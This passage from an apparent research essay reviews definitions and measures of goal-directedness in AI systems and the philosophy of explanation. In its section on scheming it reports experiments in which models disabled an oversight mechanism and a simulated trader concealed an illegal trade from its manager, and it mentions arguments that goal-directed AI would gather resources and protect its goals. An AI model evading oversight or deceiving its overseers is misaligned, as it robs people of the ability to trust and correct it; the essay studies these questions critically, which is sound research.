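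This prevents trivial utility functions from producing a large g, without an extra rule. Suppose we build U by copying the corridor robot's policy, π. A short extra program can then recover π from U, so K(π) can exceed K(U) by only a small constant. Since π does at least as well as itself, it has to satisfy the inequality, so g can't be larger than that constant.

| Proposal | Narrower goals | Better prediction | Generalisation | Time horizon | Efficiency |
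|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Fails: no account of what a goal is | Passes | Passes | Silent | Passes |
| Fernandez | Passes, if someone can define simplicity | Passes | Passes | Silent | Passes |
| Ngo | Promising, but hard to assess | Passes | Passes, if the system is competent | Passes | Passes |
| Kosoy | Goals are utility functions paired with expectations | Clear only when g is infinite | Passes | Silent | Passes strongly |

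The reviewers discuss only how Fernandez's version differs from the intentional stance, so most of its marks are the same. They consider Fernandez's and Kosoy's definitions the most promising of the four.

Alignment researchers mainly object that the intentional stance is vague about what makes one explanation better than another. This vagueness matters because people readily adopt the stance. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned them into a therapist's questions, and some users soon became emotionally attached to it. A stricter definition would need a criterion by which ELIZA's simple rules explain its replies better than its apparent sympathy does.

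Under Kosoy's definition, if g is infinite, no program can match the system, so we can predict that it will do as well as possible. At any finite g, the definition sets a minimum for the policy's complexity but no maximum. It therefore doesn't ensure that the policy has a short description, even though we would expect one for a policy that is easy to explain by its goal.

The reviewers object that Ngo's list tells us more about how goal-directedness arises than about what a goal-directed system will do. Ngo defends this choice on the grounds that no human-level AI existed to observe when he wrote, and that a system that conceals its aims will give misleading evidence anyway. He adds that if training produces a dangerous system, developers also need to know what in the training caused it.

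### Explanation, danger and resemblance

Two of the tests measure explanatory success fairly directly. The prediction test compares explanations based on goals with explanations based on mechanisms, and the generalisation test checks whether an explanation still holds in new cases and changed conditions. The restriction on what counts as a goal belongs with these tests, because if every possible behaviour fits the category, we can't use it to predict what a system will do.

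The horizon test describes the agents that people fear. Efficiency partly overlaps with the prediction test, because a system that takes the best route to its goal is easier to predict. Beyond that, efficiency adds a resemblance to an ideal rational agent.

A system can have a goal that predicts its behaviour well and still score low on time horizon and efficiency. For example, a robot that returns library books might carry one book at a time, plan no further than that book, and feel its way along the walls, so that each trip takes three times as long as it should. When the staff move a shelf, the robot searches until it finds it. When they block a corridor, it goes round, and when its gripper jams, it pushes the book along the floor. Anyone who assumes the robot wants the book back on its shelf will predict all of this, while a list of its motor commands wouldn't help with the next obstacle.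 The robot would score near the bottom on time horizon and badly on efficiency, but a researcher who concluded from this that it had hardly any goals would wrongly stop expecting it to find a way round obstacles.

If we may add a goal whenever a system looks inefficient, every system ends up efficient at something, which is the triviality problem again. For example, a defender of the efficiency test could say that the robot takes the slow route because it may also want to stay near walls, and that it is quite efficient at pursuing both goals together. That may be true, and the extra goal would improve our predictions if the robot also avoided open floor when it had no book to carry. But we have to use the prediction test and a demand for simplicity to decide which goals to add, so efficiency gives no independent evidence.

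The reviewers note that the horizon test may not apply outside alignment. They extracted the tests to make people discuss these properties, and do not claim that every definition must satisfy them. The library robot can therefore still count as strongly goal-directed over a short horizon, with the length of the horizon treated as a separate fact that affects how dangerous it is. Shah treats the pursuit of power similarly, as a consequence of having goals rather than part of the definition, because power helps with so many different goals.

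The prediction test has the same limitation as List's argument for agency. It compares goal-based explanations only with mechanical ones, so a goal-based explanation could pass even if one based on the coding agent's unnamed state explained more.

### Intuitions as data

The reviewers follow Kosoy's suggestion that philosophers can test ideas against intuitions, as scientists test theories against experimental results. A definition should agree with most of our judgements about simple, obvious cases, and may contradict one only if it does well on the others.

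There are good reasons to test a definition of goal-directedness against clear cases. A definition that gives a stone more goals than a cat describes something other than goal-directedness, even if it helps predict how stones behave. Researchers also need some agreed cases before they start, or they won't know what they are trying to measure.

The comparison with experiments is weak in one respect, however. A physicist's expectations don't change a thermometer's reading, but people's expectations can influence their intuitions about goals. People are used to explaining one another's behaviour by goals, and they readily saw a sympathetic listener in the chatbot ELIZA. Nearly all the clear cases of having goals are people, animals and simple machines, so judgements about them are poor evidence about how a language model works, though they are decent evidence of what the word "goal" means.

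Shah suspects that we often explain things by goals because we don't understand them well. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they had a better explanation. Once we know that OpenAI Five, a system that plays a team video game, learned by playing against itself, we can predict that it has never seen certain tricks, such as an opponent standing still to turn invisible. We couldn't predict that weakness just by supposing that it wants to win, as it appears to. Shah allows that supposing a goal may predict some systems' behavior in new situations very precisely. The goal would then describe the system and not just reflect our ignorance. We can find out which case applies by comparing predictions, but not by intuition.

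Ngo questions whether agency is a single thing that intuitions could reveal. He expects it to be like democracy, a loose cluster of traits with no underlying formula. He thinks researchers should ask which traits are most useful to include and how they interact, and should revise the concept as new examples come in. Intuitions would then only suggest where to start. The alignment researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also wanted to limit them to that role, because he worried that testing against intuitions would eliminate useful definitions. Shimi agreed with him that a definition could conflict with some intuitions and still be fine.

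### Definitions built for arguments about risk

After reading a draft of the review, Shah said that its definition of goals, which is based on how humans explain things, might capture what people mean by a goal but couldn't tell us that much about the risk from AI. The reviewers replied that systems that are easy to explain in terms of goals behave in ways that human intuition handles well, so we should give more weight to predictions of disaster that involve such systems. Even if we trust those predictions more, that gives us no reason to think that these systems are the dangerous ones, and the reviewers accept that systems that are harder to explain this way might be dangerous too.

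Kokotajlo proposed starting from the standard arguments about AI risk and looking for a definition of goal-directedness that makes them valid. If we can't find one, Kokotajlo argued, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. Shimi answered that it would be very hard to prove that no such definition exists. Kokotajlo replied that a serious but failed attempt to find one would still be good evidence that none exists.

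The day after the review appeared, Shimi published a fuller case against this "backward approach". He had tried it on Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any AI system with a goal would try to improve itself, protect its goal and gather resources. When he looked for the property of goal-directedness that the argument uses, he found only that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal. That was the idea he had set out to define, so working backwards had not helped him define it.

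Ngo thought this was giving up too early. Researchers could ask what kinds of thinking lead a system to gather resources and resist interference, and then what kinds of training lead to that thinking. Each answer would add content that the word "goal" lacks on its own. Shimi largely agreed, and later withdrew his objection. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he writes "I was wrong" about the backward approach and accepts that clarifying a concept should start from what people need it for. He is still interested in behaviour in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he says we really care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them worrying for safety.

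Researchers can reasonably define goal-directedness to suit their purpose, just as a doctor and a botanist can classify plants differently. The definition becomes a problem when it includes the conclusion they want to test. If we call a system goal-directed only when it would seize resources, then "goal-directed systems seize resources" is true by definition and therefore uninformative, and finding out whether a particular model is goal-directed becomes as hard as finding out whether it would seize resources. A definition based on explanation keeps the two questions separate, so we can find that the library robot has a goal and then check whether it hoards trolleys.

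### What later researchers kept

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) still uses the restriction on goals and the prediction test, and combines them in a formal measure. It scores a system against a particular utility function, or a limited class of them, by how well we can predict the system's actions by assuming it optimises that function. The score still depends on efficiency, and is highest when the system takes uniquely optimal actions and lowest when it acts at random. The measure has no separate test for time horizon, and a short-term goal can score as well as a long-term one.

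Later work also separates what a system can do from how it pursues its goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate a language model's abilities and then measure how fully it uses them on a task, so that a model with limited abilities isn't mistaken for one that lacks goal-directedness.

Writers concerned with governance have made the time horizon a criterion again. Chiappetta and Mahari, whose scheme appears in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grade AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They took these criteria from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. A system that can restate its goal but is easily redirected gets level 1 for purpose, and one that keeps its goal only within a single context or over a short horizon gets level 2. Regulators could use the levels as thresholds for managing risk, and counting the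 horizon is reasonable for that use. But courts developed these standards to judge human beings, so the standards are a doubtful guide to what explains a language model's behavior.

The older tests rely mostly on outward behaviour, but some recent researchers want other evidence as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task is an increasingly weak sign that a system has the aims its developers intended, and supplements behavioural tests with evidence about the system's internal representations.

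Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test could make goal-directedness an objective measurement. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and banning trivial utility functions doesn't settle which. A defender of the tests can vary the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there is always a finer distinction left to check. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, without defining the goal beforehand. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that cells in mouse brains track the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. A mouse that improves its behaviour step by step in this way may not find the best overall route,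 so it could score poorly on the efficiency test even if it reaches the cheese every time.

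## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Several researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains what a system does. The result depends on the comparison they use. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing. Later studies of language models compare what a model does with what it can do, or with what it seems to believe. Each comparison can rule out some rival explanations, but only those the researchers thought to include.

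### A score for goals

MacDermott and colleagues published their measure in 2024 under the name maximum entropy goal-directedness. To apply it, a researcher writes down a utility function for the suspected goal and imagines a range of systems that pursue it, some almost perfectly and others barely better than chance. (The range also includes systems that do worse than chance.) At each level of success, the researcher picks the imaginary system whose choices are otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. Picking the most random system keeps extra assumptions, such as a fondness for left turns, out of the prediction. The score is how much better the best of these noisy pursuers predicts the real system's choices than random guessing does:

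MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

U is the utility function, π is the real system's policy and q is a noisy pursuer of U. The system makes decision d in situation s, where it has n options. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, a noisy pursuer picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). If β is 0, it picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the best option more reliably.

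Suppose the library robot reaches a crossroads where one of four corridors leads to the right shelf and the other three are equally useless. Random guessing gives each corridor a probability of 0.25. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits, and each bit means that the robot's choice is, on average, twice as probable under the goal as under random guessing.

If the robot always takes the right corridor, a perfect pursuer gives that choice a probability of 1. The score is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, which is the most that a choice among four options can earn. If the robot takes the right corridor 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, the best predictor is a noisy pursuer that does the same, with a probability of about 0.067 for each useless corridor. The score is then

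0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.067/0.25) ≈ 1.34 − 0.38 = 0.96 bits.

A robot that chooses at random scores 0.

The score doesn't change if all the mistakes take the robot down the same useless corridor, because a robot whose only goal is to reach the shelf has no reason to prefer one useless corridor to another. Someone who noticed the pattern could predict the robot better, by about 0.32 bits, but would need something other than the goal to explain it, such as a habit or a sticky wheel. A robot that never takes the right corridor scores 0.42 bits, because avoiding the shelf also depends on where the shelf is. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, but note that anyone who objects can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

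Comparing a goal only with random guessing makes it easy to mistake a habit for a goal. If the shelf is always to the north, a robot that can only go north scores the full 2 bits. But if the shelf moves among the four corridors and the robot can see where the shelf is, the same robot scores 0. So the measure can distinguish this habit from a goal only if the researcher varies the situation.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes in the utility function. If these include the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score, which is the triviality problem again. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. They would score it on the text's effects on the world.

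They also prove a theorem that limits what we can learn from the score about a system's ultimate aim. Suppose a customer judges a coding agent only by whether the tests pass. The agent can then please the customer only through the test result, and the theorem implies that its score for pursuing that result is at least as high as its score for pursuing the customer's approval. If different customers want different things and the agent can see what each one wants, the theorem no longer applies, and the score for approval can be higher.

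### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard change the story in several ways to show where the measure goes wrong.

In one version of the grid there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other and nothing distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But the formula gives every behaviour in that grid a score of 0. They acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. Their argument assumes that the score measures how goal-directed a behaviour is, whereas MacDermott and colleagues treat it as evidence of goal-directedness and say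 that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't account for what the mouse believes about where the cheese is. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the empty grid, and most people would say that it was looking for cheese. It still scores 0, because the score depends only on whether the mouse's choices affect its getting cheese. A researcher could put the same mouse in a grid with cheese, but that won't help with a system that nobody can move to another environment.

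Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so its random behaviour is also its best behaviour. They accept that the measure may already handle this case, and it does, because a system with only one option always scores 0.

In their third version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If both directions are equally good, every noisy pursuer of the black hole chooses at random, so the score is again 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the score depends on how someone sets up the model. A modeller could count falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, and a mouse that always went left would then score highly. That is true, but the high score would be for the goal of falling in from the left, so it wouldn't conflict with a score of 0 for the goal of falling in.

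Adding a second mouse violates the measure's assumption that causes run in one direction, from the situation to the decision to the outcome. Both mice can smell the cheese, and each watches the other while deciding where to go, so each decision depends on the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, and so on. Researchers can use game theory instead, but they then have to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

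A defender can hold one mouse's behaviour fixed, treat it as part of the surroundings, and score the other mouse. The score measures how well the goal predicts a mouse facing this particular rival, but not what the mouse would do against a cleverer one. This matters for AI agents that work with people and with one another. But it is a limit on what we can calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

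Their strongest objection still concerns how finely to describe a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this affects the score. They calculated perfect behaviour for an agent that had to reach any square in a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and varied the region's length from one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the agent's actual goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

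Blocking the nearest squares would correct that mistake. If the agent went to another square in the region, the broader goal would be the better explanation. We can ignore finer distinctions that don't affect the predictions we care about.

### Reading goals from inside the network

If behaviour leaves so much open, we might hope to find goals by looking inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to do this with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. They start from three ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a random reward function and finds a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The third does the same but puts rewards on only a few states, so doing well requires looking further ahead. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely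 it is to have come from a later method in this list.

This definition is hard to apply to a language model, so Xu and Rivera used a substitute. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or word-fragment) in the text, and others from their errors on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. The classifier correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems by how many tokens they had learned from.

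Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier clearly detected something about how the copies had been trained, but it is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. An agent in a maze may have to plan ahead when rewards are sparse, but it isn't obvious that learning from one random fragment of a mathematics solution has a similar effect. The classifier would give the same result if it were only detecting a trace of the training method. To separate the two explanations, Xu and Rivera would need to show that the copies labelled as more goal-directed also behave that way, for example by persisting when something blocks them.

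Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal workings, so what a classifier learns from one system may not apply to another. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it represents cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, though they acknowledge that the result might be due to the classifiers themselves.

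The experiment is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activations instead of raw weights and compared copies of a single model, which share most of their internal organisation. But it is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a universal goal detector. The point about the yellow mouse doesn't really count against looking inside, because a researcher who found that the mouse represented only yellowness could predict that it would run to a lemon, which nobody could know from watching it only around cheese.

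### Whether a chosen model makes the measure subjective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures only how well a system fits the framework used to model it, and that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will of course find it.

A measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 205 km/h relative to the ground, and anyone who uses the same frame of reference will get the same figure. Similarly, once researchers have fixed a utility function, the options and the range of situations, the entropy measure gives one answer. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0, even if the researchers hoped to find a goal. The warning about finding what we look for is fairer when researchers search a very large class of utility functions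 for one that fits.

Physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, but there is no known rule for converting between goal-directedness scores based on different utility functions or situations. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in their first move takes them to different places. It therefore makes little sense to ask how goal-directed a system is without specifying the utility function and situations. But we can still test which choice of these better predicts behaviour in new situations, and the observer doesn't decide the result.

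Rajcic and Søgaard hold a similar view. They say the measures aren't fundamentally misguided, and would accept them as practical tools if researchers stated their assumptions and used the measures only in suitable settings. They reject the idea that a score reveals a property the system has regardless of the framework we use. They are right that a high score can't show this, if only because a framework nobody has tried might predict the behaviour better.

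### Willingness and ability

To separate willingness from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, calculate goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 cm high on average. A model could average 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities, but it averages 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A clumsy model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if its towers are short.

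The difficulty is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues broke a task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two of the three to five blocks in a simulated world. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of around 10%. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in that test to simulate how well it would have chosen blocks if it had measured as carefully during the building task. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In some of these, one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared.

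They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even with so few blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

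The design rules out lack of skill in the separate parts as an explanation for the poor towers. It also largely rules out the possibility that models simply get worse as a conversation gets longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single long conversation, and they generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.)

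A model might also stop measuring because it has a competing goal, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to do both, but they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A habit of taking one reading and moving on could also explain this, as could a character who cuts corners. One of their supplementary measures counts how often a model measures a block when that is its only job, which they concede can't distinguish deliberate persistence from getting stuck in a loop.

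Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The consistency shows that some general trait affects performance on all four, but that trait could equally be thoroughness or a tolerance for long answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", though it still fell short of its abilities, and did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Both results are consistent with the model adjusting its effort to please the user. Telling a model in a tower-building task that the user wants a quick answer, but that the tower must be as high as possible, would help distinguish these explanations.

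### A language model's map of its maze

A model can also do badly because it is mistaken about its situation, as the mouse in the empty grid might be. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to allow for this by comparing a model's moves with the model's own representation of the world. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to dense walls.

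The model's moves got worse as the mazes got larger and denser, which would happen with either a weak goal or limited ability. The researchers then rotated and reflected the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. None of this made a significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games lead to progress, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this association. If so, neither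 the goal nor a lack of ability explains the detours. The model is drawn to the key but is not quite trying to get it, since it often moves towards the key and then leaves it.

To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but was imprecise about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each map the probe decoded. Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

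This is a clever way to separate bad information from weak motivation, but there are reasons to treat the figure cautiously. In an open maze, two of the four directions often lead equally quickly to the goal, so even a randomly wrong map would make some mistakes look correct, and we need to know how many. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, which is odd if the model acts on the decoded map. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which they limited to one square for the model and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but each extra candidate also gives a move another way to count as right.

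The researchers also altered the activations directly to see whether this would change the model's moves. They changed the moves only by altering all the layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Altering one layer at a time at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. The probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the maze, but not that the model uses it to decide where to go.

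The design also fixes in advance what the probe can find. The probe labels each square as the model, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the maze. These labels can't show that the model treats some squares as dangerous or interesting, or groups them in a way that has no name. The researchers found the attraction to keys only because they thought of putting a key in the maze.

### Many beliefs and goals for the same behaviour

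The useless key also shows that different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. An agent might walk towards the key because it wants to reach the goal and mistakenly believes that it will need the key, or because it simply wants the key, even though it knows the key is useless.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. We can usually see an animal's actions and make a good guess at its desires, because most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate. We can then infer what it believes. With a language model, we often know neither, so many different combinations of beliefs and desires fit everything it does.

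Language models add a further difficulty, because their apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed. When they gave it an obviously fictional role, it almost always stopped role-playing when asked. A researcher who assumed that Gemini held the same belief about itself throughout would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie. A model that only talks also gives us no actions to compare with its words, whereas we can catch a person who says a safe is empty and then goes to open it.

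People's beliefs aren't perfectly definite either. Smith and colleagues imagine a man who says that he left his keycard at home. He may have no precise belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which of many detailed descriptions of his belief is correct. There may also be no fact about how finely to describe a mouse's desire for cheese. A little vagueness of this kind is harmless, because all the detailed descriptions of the man's belief predict that he will look for the card at home. But the two explanations of the walk towards the key predict different behaviour once the agent learns that nothing in the maze is locked.

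Smith and colleagues recommend testing such disagreements by changing what the system has reason to believe. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. If it gives up or tries something else, it may be taking the owner's beliefs into account. For the maze, a researcher could add a sentence saying that the key opens nothing. An agent that went for the key because of a false belief should then ignore it, while one that wants the key itself should still go for it.

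Reading a model's written reasoning can also help. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, Smith and colleagues think we can generally take this as evidence of deception. But the absence of such a statement isn't evidence of honesty, because models don't always write down what influences their answers, and later models may do more of their reasoning without words. Internal probes might reveal beliefs that behaviour doesn't, but researchers need examples with known answers to train and check them. Such examples were easy to get for the maze, because its walls are visible. Nobody has a comparable set of examples in which it is known whether the model intended to deceive.

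### Chimpanzees and scheming

The question of intent matters most in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this research repeats the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers thought she was combining words to make new meanings, but they had no way of knowing how often she would produce an apt pair by chance.

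The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee named Nim. When he watched videos of Nim with his trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange over and over, in no particular order. Terrace proposed that Nim had learned to keep signing until the food came. Under that explanation, Nim still has a goal, but he doesn't need to know any grammar.

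Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in work on scheming: excitement about a startling claim, researchers who hope to confirm it, striking anecdotes without proper controls, and no clear theory of what would count as evidence. They also distinguish a capability from a propensity. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled a mechanism for overseeing them. This shows that the models can disable oversight, but it is poor evidence that they tend to, because a model that just follows instructions would do the same.

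They accept that training with badly specified rewards can produce unwanted goals, and that models could learn deceptive strategies from the many examples in human writing. They ask for better experiments because they think the risk is serious.

Researchers who study scheming can defend the experiment as a test of capability, which was part of what they claimed to show. Knowing that a model can disable oversight is useful, since a careless user might give it a similar instruction. But the capability doesn't justify saying the model has a hidden goal of its own.

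They can also object that the comparison with apes is unfair, because an experimenter can run a language model thousands of times from the same starting point and change a single sentence, which nobody could do with Washoe. This is a good reply where researchers have run such tests, as they did in the shutdown experiments, but it doesn't apply to a claim that rests on a few alarming transcripts.

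An experiment with an imaginary trading company shows how much the choice of controls matters. A model playing a trader receives an inside tip, trades on it illegally, and sometimes hides the reason from its manager. Summerfield and colleagues cite the experiment among the evidence that models may deceive without being told to. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have taken the elaborate scenario as a cue to play a dishonest trader, without intending to deceive any real person. Repeating the same experiment wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because both predict the lie.

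Researchers could instead let the model discover that the manager already knows about the tip. A model that lies to avoid being caught should stop, since the lie no longer works. One that is acting out a story might confess or keep lying, depending on where it thinks the story is going, so a confession alone wouldn't settle which explanation is right. A better test might remove the drama by giving the model the same tip, rule and chance to conceal the trade during a long day of routine work. If it still hid the trade at about the same rate, role-play would be a much less plausible explanation.

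## Comparing explanations when some have not been thought of

When several explanations fit the evidence, people usually believe the one that explains it best. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an open jar of jam in the kitchen one morning, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation is more contrived. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier reasoned the same way when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Each inferred that an unknown planet was responsible, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

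Researchers make the same kind of inference when they explain a coding agent's edits by a goal, a habit or a character. But they can only choose from explanations somebody has thought of, and the true one may not be among them.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this an objection to inference to the best explanation in general. We compare only the explanations that people have proposed, so the one we choose may be only "the best of a bad lot". Before we believe it, we need some reason to think that the true explanation is among them, and comparing them doesn't provide one. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) adds that the problem would remain even if the best of all possible explanations were usually true, because we may not have thought of that one.

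Philosophers disagree about how much the objection assumes. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, reads it as assuming that the truth is always more likely to be among the explanations nobody has formulated, which would be hard to defend for the dirty plate. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, gives a weaker version, in which we may have no reason to think that any of the available explanations is true. I think this is the version to worry about, because anyone who wants to believe the best available explanation then has to give a reason to think the candidates include the true one.

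One response to the objection is to draw a weaker conclusion. According to *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott 2021), Peter Lipton already accepts van Fraassen's point in his influential account, and claims only that the best explanation is more likely to be true than its rivals on the list. Theo Kuipers similarly concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than those rivals. These conclusions are safe, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know more than which of two explanations is better, because both could be wrong.

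Lipton and Alan Musgrave also proposed that we should believe the best explanation only if it is good enough in its own right. *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* (Iranzo 2001) argues that our justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals at all. Both proposals need a way to judge an explanation by itself, and philosophers haven't agreed on a general one.

Davey (2024) argues in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* that we may compare explanations and infer the best one, but only once we have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. We usually have those beliefs only late in an inquiry. If Davey is right, researchers who study the motives of language models may not be entitled to make this inference yet.

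### Theories that nobody had thought of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this worry back before van Fraassen to John Stuart Mill, who observed that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for everything we know. He thought there were probably a thousand more that our minds are "unfitted to conceive". Pierre Duhem later asked why light had to be either a swarm of projectiles or a wave in some medium, the two theories of the time, and not something else. Physicists now describe light with a quantum theory that matches neither.

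In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls an explanation an unconceived alternative if nobody has formulated it, it fits the evidence about as well as the accepted theory, and working scientists would take it seriously. The last condition excludes rivals that are easy to invent for any theory, such as a powerful demon that arranges our experience to make the theory look true. That kind of rival threatens all our beliefs equally, so it doesn't raise a special problem for science.

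Stanford's evidence comes from the history of science. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to the theories of the present. Each time, the evidence for the accepted theory also supported its successor, which nobody had thought of yet. Stanford claims that this happened repeatedly in virtually every field, and that scientists had not merely overlooked or dismissed the later theories. He infers that our own best theories probably also have alternatives that nobody has thought of.

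Philip Kitcher answers that scientists should consider a rival explanation when somebody produces one. This is good advice about what to test, since nobody can test an explanation that hasn't been stated. It is less helpful for deciding how confident to be, because we may have failed to name a rival only because we lack imagination.

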